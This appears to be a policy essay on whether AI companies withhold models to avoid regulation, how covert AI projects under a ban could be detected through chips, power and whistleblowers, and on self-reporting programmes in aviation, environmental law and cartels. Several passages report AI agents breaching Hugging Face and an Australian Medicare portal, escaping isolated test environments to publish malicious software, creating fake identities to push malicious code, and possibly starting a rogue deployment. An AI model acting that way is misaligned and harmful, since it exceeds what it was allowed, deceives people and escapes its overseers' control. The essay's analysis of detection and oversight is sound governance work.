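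Competitors can learn from a released model by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through some 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An unreleased model cannot be copied this way. The risk of theft is a weaker reason to withhold a model, because customers normally use a model over the internet and never receive the file. It is a better reason to disclose little about how the model works, or to keep its existence secret.

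No public statement, leaked document or testimony has so far shown that a frontier company kept a model from the public because it expected regulation. The people Axios cites talked about dangerous models and executives who might put profit before safety. When Anthropic removed material from METR's assessment, it said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. Delaney and Acharya warned that an AI disaster could lead to crippling rules, but they did not suggest that companies were hiding models to avoid them.

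That absence is only weak evidence, and Congress could investigate further. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, though mainly to see METR's full findings.

Companies also can't rely on withholding a model to avoid regulation. Andrš (2026) says in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act may apply to models a company never releases. If a law applies to internal use, withholding a model helps a company avoid that law only if the company also hides the model's existence from officials.

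### What the companies disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI have done surprisingly little to hide that their internal models exist. Anthropic announced in November that a staff mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Its 2026 risk report gives test results for a model known only as Model 2, which beat Mythos 5 on research tasks, according to AInauten's *Anthropic Model 2 Defeats Mythos 5 in Internal R&D Tests*. The same month, OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict text, a basic measure of their progress.

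METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the independent tester's access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between March and June. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to help an outsider publish this conclusion.

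METR's later work at Anthropic is even harder to reconcile with such a motive. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI. Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at public models could argue that progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. Anthropic voluntarily handed over the internal results, which revealed the acceleration and strengthened the case for the legislation that many Democrats now want.

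Both companies have also published reports of their models' misbehaviour. Lemieux and Abouzeid analysed 18 incidents from these reports and from independent tests in *Deviant Machines* (2026). In the most serious, about 700 agents based on an internal OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models reached real systems during exercises that were supposed to be isolated. In one, a model published a malicious software package that 15 computers installed.

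Some AI executives have asked for rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed making companies wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a new model to help build a stronger one. Patel would also require them to release the model during the wait. Sam Altman of OpenAI has endorsed industry-wide limits on AI development. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that Anthropic and OpenAI both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety.

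The companies may still care about regulation. Like Whirlpool, a large AI company may want rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. Anthropic also sold shares to the public this autumn, so investors were another audience for evidence that its models were improving quickly. But a company that mainly wanted to keep lawmakers from noticing its progress would behave very differently.

### What they disclosed late or in part

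The published evidence is still incomplete because Anthropic removed most of the information that METR had found most useful for its conclusions. METR negotiated the right to disclose such removals and described the missing information in general terms, but readers cannot check its reasoning. Lorica notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, so the missing evidence could matter a good deal. METR also lacked unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

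In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and left out its estimate, which regulators might care about. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

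The public sentence was not false, and the private report also described the estimate as more likely too high than too low. But the public sentence made a close call sound settled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. A company has an obvious reason to describe a result near such a threshold cautiously. It is unknown whether Anthropic had government or competitors in mind, or only wanted a simple sentence. Anthropic did let METR publish the difference between the public sentence and the private report.

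In October METR had reviewed another part of Anthropic's risk report, on the danger that its models might act against human wishes. METR saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission is more troubling than a missing technical detail because it made the company's safeguards look better. In theory, unravelling should prevent such omissions, because readers assume the worst about whatever a company withholds, but readers of a long and mostly candid report may not think to do so.

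OpenAI's most serious delay in disclosure followed a June 2026 incident in which one of its agents breached an Australian portal for data on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

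Three months is a long time to leave a government unaware that somebody has entered its systems, but OpenAI may not have known about the intrusion for all of that time. According to Fortune, the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. It may have found some only when it searched old records after the Hugging Face attack. How much of the delay was concealment depends on when OpenAI first understood what the agent had done. Fear of regulation is a plausible motive for waiting, but so are embarrassment, concern about legal liability, and a wish to finish the investigation first.

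The Australian reaction did show other companies that disclosing a breach can make regulation more likely. The incident had only minor direct effects, but the headline suggests that the government began to plan tighter rules in response. The next company to find such a breach will know this. It will also know that the owner of the breached system may discover the breach before the company discloses it, and that a long silence would then look much worse.

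This is roughly how the Hugging Face attack became public. Hugging Face reported in July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI then said that its models were responsible. OpenAI deserves some credit for later publishing a technical report, but it could hardly have kept the attack secret. Such disclosures are weaker evidence of a company's openness than disclosures of things no outsider would have noticed. Lemieux and Abouzeid acknowledge that they could study only incidents that had been disclosed. Misbehaviour that stayed within a company's own computers has no outside victim to report it.

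OpenAI and Anthropic appear to have become less willing to let the UK's AI Security Institute test their models. In September 2026, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the institute would reportedly not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. As recently as June, Anthropic had cited the institute's work on Fable as evidence of careful testing.

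In between, the institute had tested agents built on Mythos 5 and on an OpenAI model. The agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some created fake identities to persuade a programmer to accept malicious code. There is no direct evidence that the companies disliked the results, although the timing fits. Anthropic also gave METR deep access to its research during the same months, so if it was trying to avoid scrutiny, it was doing so very selectively.

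### Companies that moved, stayed quiet or avoided Europe

An AI company can also respond to rules by leaving the country. The best-known recent case is Manus, a Chinese start-up that launched an AI agent in March 2025. In April the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in it. The US Treasury began asking whether the deal broke the rules on American investment in Chinese AI, which had taken effect that January. By the summer Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore, dismissed most of its staff in China and stopped offering its product there.

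The American investment rules probably explain much of the move. Manus also depended on American models, including Claude, whose developers do not offer them in China. Being based in Singapore made it easier to raise American money, buy American technology and sell to foreign customers. Manus wanted American regulators and investors to stop seeing it as a Chinese company. It was not hiding its work, and the move had little to do with rules on dangerous AI.

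That worked until December 2025, when Meta agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese laws on technology exports and foreign investment, and Chinese authorities reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country. In April China prohibited the acquisition and ordered the companies to undo it. Moving its legal seat did not protect Manus, because the Chinese government still had power over its founders and regarded the technology as Chinese.

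The decision gives other Chinese founders who expect to need foreign investors or a foreign buyer a reason to leave before they develop anything valuable in China. This would be an effect of anticipated regulation, but the regulation is export control, and it would be hard to count founders who left before anyone had heard of them.

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 and announced that its only product would be a safe superintelligence. The company opened offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. It has published almost nothing about its research. By April 2025 investors valued it at $32 billion, although it had no product.

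No rule seems to explain this silence. The founders said from the start that they wanted to avoid the pressure of product launches, and a small company with an unusual research idea has plenty of reason to hide it from much larger rivals. One of its offices is in California, which regulates AI more actively than most American states. In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually, so that people could see what it can do. Like Preventive, the company shows how secretive a start-up can be when a few rich investors do not ask for customers. Outsiders cannot judge whether regulation would make it even more secretive.

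The clearest statements that regulation led companies to withhold AI products concern Europe. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the European Union because of the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Meta's decision was mainly a response to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, rather than the AI Act. A month earlier, Ireland's data protection regulator had asked Meta to delay training AI on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts.

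Meta still planned to offer the models in Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law. This suggests that Meta was responding more to how it expected European officials to apply the law than to the law's wording, which makes the decision a fairly clear case of a response to anticipated regulation. But Meta announced the decision openly, and it had good reason to, since European customers who missed out on a product might complain to their governments.

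Apple gave a different reason when it delayed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in June 2024. It said the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires large platforms to work with rivals' products, might force it to weaken users' privacy and security. The features reached European iPhones in April 2025, while the Act was still in force. Apple may have found a way to comply, or it may have exaggerated the difficulty to put pressure on regulators. Google's chatbot Bard also arrived late in the EU, in July 2023, after the Irish regulator asked for more information about how it protected personal data.

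European officials could read about all these products and watch people use them elsewhere, so withholding them concealed nothing. A company can easily be frank about such a decision, because it can blame the regulator and keep selling to everyone else. A company that kept a model from the whole world for fear of regulation would not have the same reasons to explain itself.

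## Whether an AI project could be hidden from a ban

A laboratory that kept training frontier models under a ban would have to hide the work, whereas a company that withholds a chatbot from Europe can announce its decision. No country has banned frontier AI, so nobody has yet tried to evade such a ban. Arguments about whether the work would continue in secret rely on engineering estimates and the history of arms control.

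### What Belrose predicted

Belrose's 2023 predictions of illegal labs, departing researchers and loopholes were for a pause that only some countries joined. Belrose considered a worldwide pause very unlikely, since each government could gain money and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and carrying on in secret. Belrose expected governments outside a partial pause to try to attract AI investment and get ahead while they could, and the pause would lose its purpose once they caught up. Belrose also expected enforcement to become harder as hardware got cheaper. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years, or 16-fold per decade.

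Better detection would not prevent all of this. A researcher who takes a job in a country without a ban has nothing to hide from that country's government. An illegal lab that rents foreign hardware is more exposed, because the hardware's owner can observe how customers use it. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist conclude that cloud companies could probably detect developers who split or alter their computing jobs to avoid regulation. Such checks would also close some of Belrose's loopholes, but only where the cloud company's government wants it to check.

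For a secret laboratory in a country that enforces the ban, the outcome depends largely on q, the chance of discovery. A ban simplifies the hiding model. A developer who comes forward has to stop, so p is 1 and the benefit of disclosure, B, is close to zero. Hiding then pays if

(1 − q)C > K + qF

Here C is the value of the project that the ban would end. With the earlier figures (C = 100, K = 10) and no penalty, hiding is worthwhile unless the chance of discovery is above 90 per cent. A penalty of 100 lowers this threshold to 45 per cent, and a penalty of 900 lowers it to 9 per cent. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an online essay, applies similar reasoning to governments that might cheat on an agreement.

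### The draft agreement and its defenders

The most detailed plan for a ban comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders believe that superintelligence would probably kill everyone if anybody built it soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous AI research but leave today's useful applications available.

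According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares such proposals, the draft would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Training GPT-4 probably took about 20 times the upper limit. Monitoring would also cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit for AI hardware. Owners would move their chips into monitored data centres. Auditors might work inside companies that used to do AI research, much as two government inspectors work at each American nuclear power plant. Countries that cheated would face sanctions and, as a last resort, the destruction of their AI infrastructure. These penalties make F enormous in theory, though a nuclear-armed government might doubt that anyone would bomb its data centres.

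MIRI's staff accept that some chips would go unmonitored. One of them guessed that the number would be between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents, and expected it to shrink as chips wore out. He was optimistic that this would be too few for a serious attempt at superintelligence. A hidden project would also have trouble recruiting, and would learn little from other researchers if they had stopped working on the subject or could no longer publish.

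A slower project is also more likely to be discovered. If hidden projects have a 20 per cent chance of discovery each year, q is 20 per cent for one that takes a year and 67 per cent for one that takes five years. In the model, a smaller and slower project therefore has a lower C as well as a higher q.

A ban holds back everyone who obeys it, so a secret project that advances slowly can still overtake companies that have stopped. Participants in an online discussion of AI regulation pointed out that if a rule instead allowed research but required developers to share it, someone working alone in secret would usually fall behind.

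The MIRI team member also argued that inspectors could focus on a small number of people. He guessed in 2025 that without the 500 most important researchers, algorithmic progress would fall to about a third of its rate at the time. He thought AI systems were not yet good enough to drive the research themselves, and warned that verification would become harder once they were. METR's finding that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026 suggests that this has begun. If AI allows a project to use fewer researchers, there are also fewer people who might report it.

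### What gives a large project away

*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Frontier AI needs a lot of it, and the chips that supply it are physical objects.

Few companies can make frontier AI chips. The Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Sales records can therefore help trace who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that it could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres contain many other specialised parts, whose suppliers' records could also reveal an undeclared site.

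Electricity use can also reveal a large AI project. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts (MW), roughly as much as 120,000 American homes. A site of that size is also hard to build unnoticed. Analysts can use commercial satellite images to identify the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and cooling equipment of data centres that use at least 50 to 100 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. In its case studies of sites in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, the images contradicted some of what the companies had announced. The images cannot show how many chips are inside a building, or of what type.

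People may be the most serious risk to a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), an earlier version of the *Mechanisms* report, judged that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews were likely to be effective. Governments could use both almost immediately, whereas most of the technical methods in the report need years of development. Intelligence services can combine this information with intercepted messages and satellite images. Outsiders do not know how good these services are, so estimates from public evidence may understate q.

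Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten ways to detect a violation. They concluded that none was foolproof, but that several together could cover one another's weaknesses. If the methods work independently, the combined chance of detection is

q = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂)(1 − q₃)…

Five independent methods that each had a 30 per cent chance of detecting a hidden project would together find 83 per cent of such projects. The true figure is lower because the methods are not fully independent. A small project uses less power, occupies a less conspicuous building and employs fewer people, so it is harder to detect by every method.

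The most thorough assessment of reliability is *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, such as that algorithms would improve quickly and that developers could train large models across many small sites. They found that governments could not yet verify detailed rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. A complete shutdown is simpler to check, because inspectors at a known site only have to confirm that the chips are off. Undeclared sites are harder to check, and for these a government still depends heavily on its own satellites and spies.

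### How large a project could stay hidden

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that outsiders can find most data centres of at least 10,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 10 MW, if the owners don't try to hide them. This threshold comes from a single study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all those below it. If owners do try to hide them, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. They estimate that a hidden cluster could contain at most roughly a million chips, because about that many probably have no traceable owner.

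The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reached a higher figure for a government that prepares in advance. In its scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The scenario's supporting research, quoted in the comments on *Additional research for Plan A*, considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power (an 80 per cent range) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of discovery once the project is running. The group says that its members had different intuitions and that it remains very uncertain.

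This estimate is larger than the others partly because the scenario takes place later, when the world has far more chips. In one version, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents and the world has about 200 million. The estimates also differ in scope, since Koopmanschap and Barten's range is for a single site and the AI Futures Project's is for all the chips a country has diverted.

The table shows how long hidden clusters of different sizes would take to reach three limits, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum. The lowest limit is MIRI's, and other proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison use the higher two.

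| Number of H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A cluster too small for satellites to identify reliably could therefore break MIRI's limit within a month. This alone would achieve little, since GPT-4 was already well above the limit in 2023. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take 100,000 chips most of a year, and would be much more likely to be discovered. The chance of discovery, q, is therefore low for a technical violation but considerably higher for an attempt to overtake today's leading companies.

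Careful estimates of q are hard to find. One participant in an online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan guessed that espionage would have a more than 70 per cent chance of revealing a covert project if the great powers had already destroyed their own chip-making machines. If that guess is right, any penalty above about 29 would make hiding a losing choice under the model's figures.

However, a government might value the project far more than the model assumes. If its leaders believe that the first superintelligence would give them lasting dominance, C is so large that a penalty deters them only if discovery is almost certain. The same participant doubted that leaders would think this way, because those frightened enough to ban AI would not want to build it in secret. Another replied that each side could still gain by slightly exceeding the agreed limit. Much of the disagreement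 about covert projects is over this question of motive, which better satellites cannot settle.

### Cheaper algorithms and scattered computers

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory onwards instead of relying on searches for secret data centres, mainly because training across distant sites (distributed training) may become practical on a large scale. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could then match one site with 100,000. Each would use about 6 MW, too little to be detected reliably. Even if this made training 30 per cent more expensive, a government could easily afford it. Such a scattered project would begin to resemble the bitcoin mines that survived China's ban.

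Chips are also closer to what the agreement is meant to control. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that more than 80 per cent of the electricity used by data centres went to work other than AI, so inspectors who visited every large data centre would waste most of their time. They would also ask to enter buildings that run secret government networks. Fewer than 20 factories make the necessary chips, and counting the chips as they leave the factory works just as well when they end up at small sites.

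This approach cannot account for chips sold before monitoring began. Governments that expect an agreement have a reason to set some chips aside while doing so is still legal, which is why the AI Futures Project assumed that diversion would start a year before the deal.

MIRI is more optimistic about catching distributed projects. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep one secret. Scher and Thiergart, who also work with MIRI, were considering cheating by a major government. A private group would be much easier to find, because it has to buy or borrow its chips and cannot control what the police investigate.

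Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a project needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 10,000 in two years, and q would fall even if inspectors did their work just as well. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before any other part of enforcement.

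A ban could slow this trend if it also restricted research on algorithms, as MIRI's draft would. But research is harder to detect than a large training run. In an early study cited by the MIRI team member, about two-thirds of recent innovations needed less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so controls on chips would miss most such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check compliance, including several for finding covert projects. A secret team could still make progress on methods with little hardware, but testing them at full scale would require a large cluster.

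### Why governments may refuse inspection

Governments could raise q by allowing inspectors into more places, but each would then reveal more to its rivals. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this problem to explain why arms control is rare. As *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes their argument, access that reassures one country may also show it weaknesses in the other that it could exploit in a war. An inspection thorough enough to detect cheating may therefore expose more than the inspected country will accept. Both countries may then prefer no agreement, even if each would rather stop than race.

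Suppose two governments need q to be at least 45 per cent before they trust each other to comply, and each values the agreement at 50. They can agree if inspections that achieve this would expose secrets worth 30, but not if the secrets are worth 70. Weaker inspections would expose less but leave q too low for either government to trust the other.

In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments alone could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors might also spy. The two sides had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

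Daley places AI between missiles and biological weapons in how easy it is to hide. A missile silo is large, fixed and easy to recognise, but equipment that grows dangerous microbes can also make beer or vaccines. A big cluster of AI chips is fairly easy to see, but the same machines may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs. An inspector who checks what they compute could also learn how a rival builds its best models and how quickly it could expand in a crisis.

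Harack and colleagues propose a technical way around much of this. Each country's data centres would produce a coded fingerprint of every computation. The fingerprint would reveal nothing by itself, but it would make later changes to the record detectable. A neutral data centre, built and guarded by both sides, would compare the fingerprints with the full records and report only whether the work had followed the rules. Harack and colleagues think some of the equipment could be ready after several months of focused work, but nobody has built the whole system.

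Daley doubts that such systems can protect every secret from a determined government. Better analysis extracts more from the same data, so improving the monitoring can make a country less willing to accept it. The fingerprints also cover only the chips a country has declared. To look for undeclared chips, inspectors may need to enter the military and intelligence sites that the country least wants them to see.

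This conflict is much milder when a government inspects companies under its own laws. The government can require access and punish refusal, and what its inspectors learn need not reach a foreign rival. The illegal labs in Belrose's prediction would be private organisations hiding from their own government, so they should be considerably more likely to be discovered than the estimates for a secret state project suggest.

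## Programmes that reward self-reporting

Even a government that can send inspectors wherever it likes will miss some of what companies hide. It can learn more by giving people a reason to come forward. For breaches of existing rules, that reason is usually a smaller penalty.

### How large the discount should be

Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out the theory in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Suppose that the fine for a chemical spill is $100,000 and that the regulator discovers one spill in five. A factory owner who hides a spill expects to lose $20,000 (0.2 × $100,000). If the regulator lowers the fine to $20,000, or a dollar less, for anyone who reports a spill, the owner no longer gains anything by hiding it, and deterrence is no weaker because a spill still costs the owner the same on average.

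If 100 factories have a spill in a year, the regulator would previously have caught 20 of them and collected $2 million. With the offer in place, all 100 report and pay a total of $2 million, and the regulator saves the cost of finding the 20. Kaplow and Shavell add that the owner pays a known sum instead of risking a larger fine. An owner whom a $100,000 fine would bankrupt might willingly pay a little more than $20,000 to avoid that risk. The economist Robert Innes added in 1999 that owners who report can start cleaning up sooner.

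The regulator still has to be able to find one unreported spill in five. If it dismisses its investigators because owners are reporting their spills, owners will soon expect to lose less than $20,000 by keeping quiet, and will stop reporting. The discount also has to grow as detection gets harder. If the regulator discovers only one unreported spill in a hundred, it can charge those who report no more than $1,000.

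A larger discount than this brings in more reports but does less to deter the offence. With a complete waiver, an owner could spill chemicals at will and avoid punishment by reporting each spill. Programmes that waive the whole penalty therefore tend to exclude deliberate or repeated breaches, take back whatever the offender gained, or pardon only one member of a group.

### Near misses in aviation

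In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain, and that airline had warned only its own pilots. *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA, traces the American system for reporting such mistakes to the investigation of the crash, which showed how little information people in aviation shared.

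The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon decided that people would report more freely to a third party and asked NASA to receive the reports. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the current rules. Anyone can send NASA a report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA stamps the part of the form with the sender's name, returns it as proof of the report, and keeps no copy. It then deletes anything else that might identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask who they were, and a federal regulation forbids it to use the reports for enforcement. These protections don't cover reports of crimes or accidents, which NASA passes on with the names attached.

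The FAA may still learn of a mistake another way, such as from a controller who saw it on radar. It can then record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the pilot reported the mistake to NASA within ten days. The violation must also have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. A pilot whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years does not qualify.

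These rules leave a pilot who made an honest mistake little reason to stay silent. The pilot only has to fill in a form. Reporting to NASA does not make the FAA more likely to find out, and it removes the main penalties if the FAA finds out anyway. AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to get this protection. They therefore have the most reason to report mistakes that somebody else may have noticed, so NASA probably receives fewer reports of mistakes that only the pilot knew about.

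NASA has collected well over 1.5 million reports and, according to the FAA, has never breached their confidentiality. It is unclear how much safer the reports have made flying. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) cites a 2004 finding by Congress's audit office that the two agencies had no formal national programme for evaluating the reporting system. Fatal crashes have become much rarer since the 1970s, but aircraft, navigation equipment and training have improved too.

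### Companies that report their own pollution

The EPA introduced its Audit Policy in 1995 for companies that break environmental law and discover the violation themselves. A company has 21 days from the discovery to tell the agency. It normally has to correct the violation within 60 days and take steps to prevent another.

An EPA fine usually combines a penalty based on how serious the violation was with an amount that recovers the money the company saved by breaking the rule. The Audit Policy reduces or waives the penalty but still recovers the savings, so a company cannot profit by polluting and then confessing. The agency also says, without guaranteeing it, that it will not refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy excludes repeat violations, violations that caused serious harm, and violations that a regulator would probably have found without the company's help.

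Toffel and Short counted nearly 3,500 facilities that disclosed violations between 1997 and 2003. Some had shipped hazardous waste illegally or failed to install pollution controls, but others had only neglected paperwork. *Corporate self policing and the environment* (2006) compared 551 companies that used the policy between 1998 and 2000 with 551 others that regulators had caught breaking environmental law. Large companies were more likely to use it than small ones. Companies tended to use it more for failures to report than for illegal emissions, so it may reveal least about the most serious violations.

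The two groups of researchers disagree about whether enforcement encourages disclosure. In a separate 2008 study, Short and Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. The 2006 study found no evidence that inspections and enforcement had this effect, perhaps because of its comparison group. Regulators had caught all 551 companies in that group, none of which had used the policy, so these companies had presumably faced more scrutiny than a typical company. That would make an effect of inspections hard to see.

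Toffel and Short also examined what happened after facilities subject to the Clean Air Act disclosed violations. They measured toxic releases from abnormal events, such as burst or overfilled tanks. On average, facilities that disclosed went on to have fewer such events, and regulators inspected them less. But they found strong evidence of both changes only at facilities that already had clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), the published version of the study, they concluded that disclosers had improved enough to justify the lighter enforcement.

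A company that discloses a violation has to pay for regular internal audits, and it draws attention to itself by admitting that it broke the law. A company with much worse to hide would probably avoid both, so a regulator can learn something about a company from its disclosure. However, the facilities chose whether to disclose, and a manager who has already decided to clean up a plant is more likely to report its violations. The accidents might therefore have declined without the policy.

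Some EPA staff, however, saw a disclosure as a sign of further problems. A former EPA lawyer told the researchers that the agency tended to treat one as a "red flag", and an inspector reasoned that a facility that had made one mistake was probably making others. The agency had not formally promised fewer inspections, so a company considering disclosure could not know which reaction to expect.

In 2010 Short and Toffel published a further study, described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, of when companies keep the promises they make under the policy. Companies were more likely to do so if regulators inspected them and their competitors often, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of penalties. General scrutiny seems to help, but a regulator that pressures a particular company to confess may get a promise that the company largely fails to keep.

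### The first cartel member to confess

A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to fix prices or share out customers instead of competing. Under an antitrust leniency programme, only the first member to confess escapes punishment. The US Department of Justice has had such a programme since 1978 and greatly expanded it in 1993.

Leniency makes cartel members distrust one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two members expects 30 in future profits from the cartel and would pay a fine of 100 if the government discovered it, which has a 10 per cent chance of happening without a confession. If both keep quiet, silence is worth 30 − 10 = 20 to each. If one confesses, the other pays the full 100. The firm that confesses gives up its profits but pays no fine, so confessing is worth zero. When a firm thinks there is a chance r that its partner will confess, it should get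 there first if

100r > 20(1 − r)

This holds once r is above one in six. Each firm also knows its partner is making the same calculation, which makes both more nervous. Without leniency, neither would have much reason to worry, because a partner who confessed would pay the fine too.

Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tested the effect of the 1993 reform on all the cartel cases the US government brought over 20 years. Lapenta (2023), in *The future of leniency programmes*, a background note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), explains that the number of cartels discovered rose immediately after the reform, then quickly fell back to its earlier level. The initial rise still appeared after Miller allowed for the state of the economy, the department's budget and the size of its fines.

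In Miller's interpretation, leniency first exposed more of the existing cartels and then discouraged firms from forming new ones. But he could observe only the cartels that the government discovered, and the same pattern can have a less welcome explanation, as these invented figures show.

| Period | Cartels in existence | Share discovered | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 100 | 10% | 10 |
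| Just after it | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Later, if leniency deters cartels | 50 | 20% | 10 |
| Later, if investigators do less other work | 100 | 10% | 10 |

The economists Joseph Harrington and Myong-Hun Chang used a model to show how the bottom row could come about. According to Lapenta, they conclude that leniency reduces the number of cartels if the authority keeps up its other investigations. If confessions take up so much staff time that the authority investigates less on its own, leniency can either reduce or increase the number of cartels. Evidence from Europe is less encouraging than Miller's. Steffen Brenner studied the European Commission's first leniency programme, of 1996, and found no evidence that it made collusion harder, although his data ended too soon to cover an important revision in 2002.

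The Commission came to depend heavily on confessions. Lapenta cites a review of its cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two of the investigations had begun with a firm seeking immunity. Between 2015 and 2021, leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 per cent. Lapenta doubts that they fell because few cartels were left to confess, since some American and European studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has been fairly stable for decades.

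Applications have since partly recovered. OECD (2025) counted 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, but a later OECD review found that applications in 2022–2024 were still below their 2015–2017 level.

### What makes people come forward

Leniency gives companies no reason to report themselves if they expect no penalty, so all these programmes need a real chance that unreported violations will be discovered. Officials at an OECD discussion of leniency in 2023 concluded that it has to be coupled with a "genuine threat" of discovery. That threat can come from whistleblowers as well as inspectors. In January 2026 the Justice Department paid its first antitrust whistleblower award, $1 million, for information about bid rigging on a used-vehicle auction website. *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*, a report by the law firm A&O Shearman, raises the possibility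 that companies will seek leniency sooner because they fear that an employee or customer will report them first.

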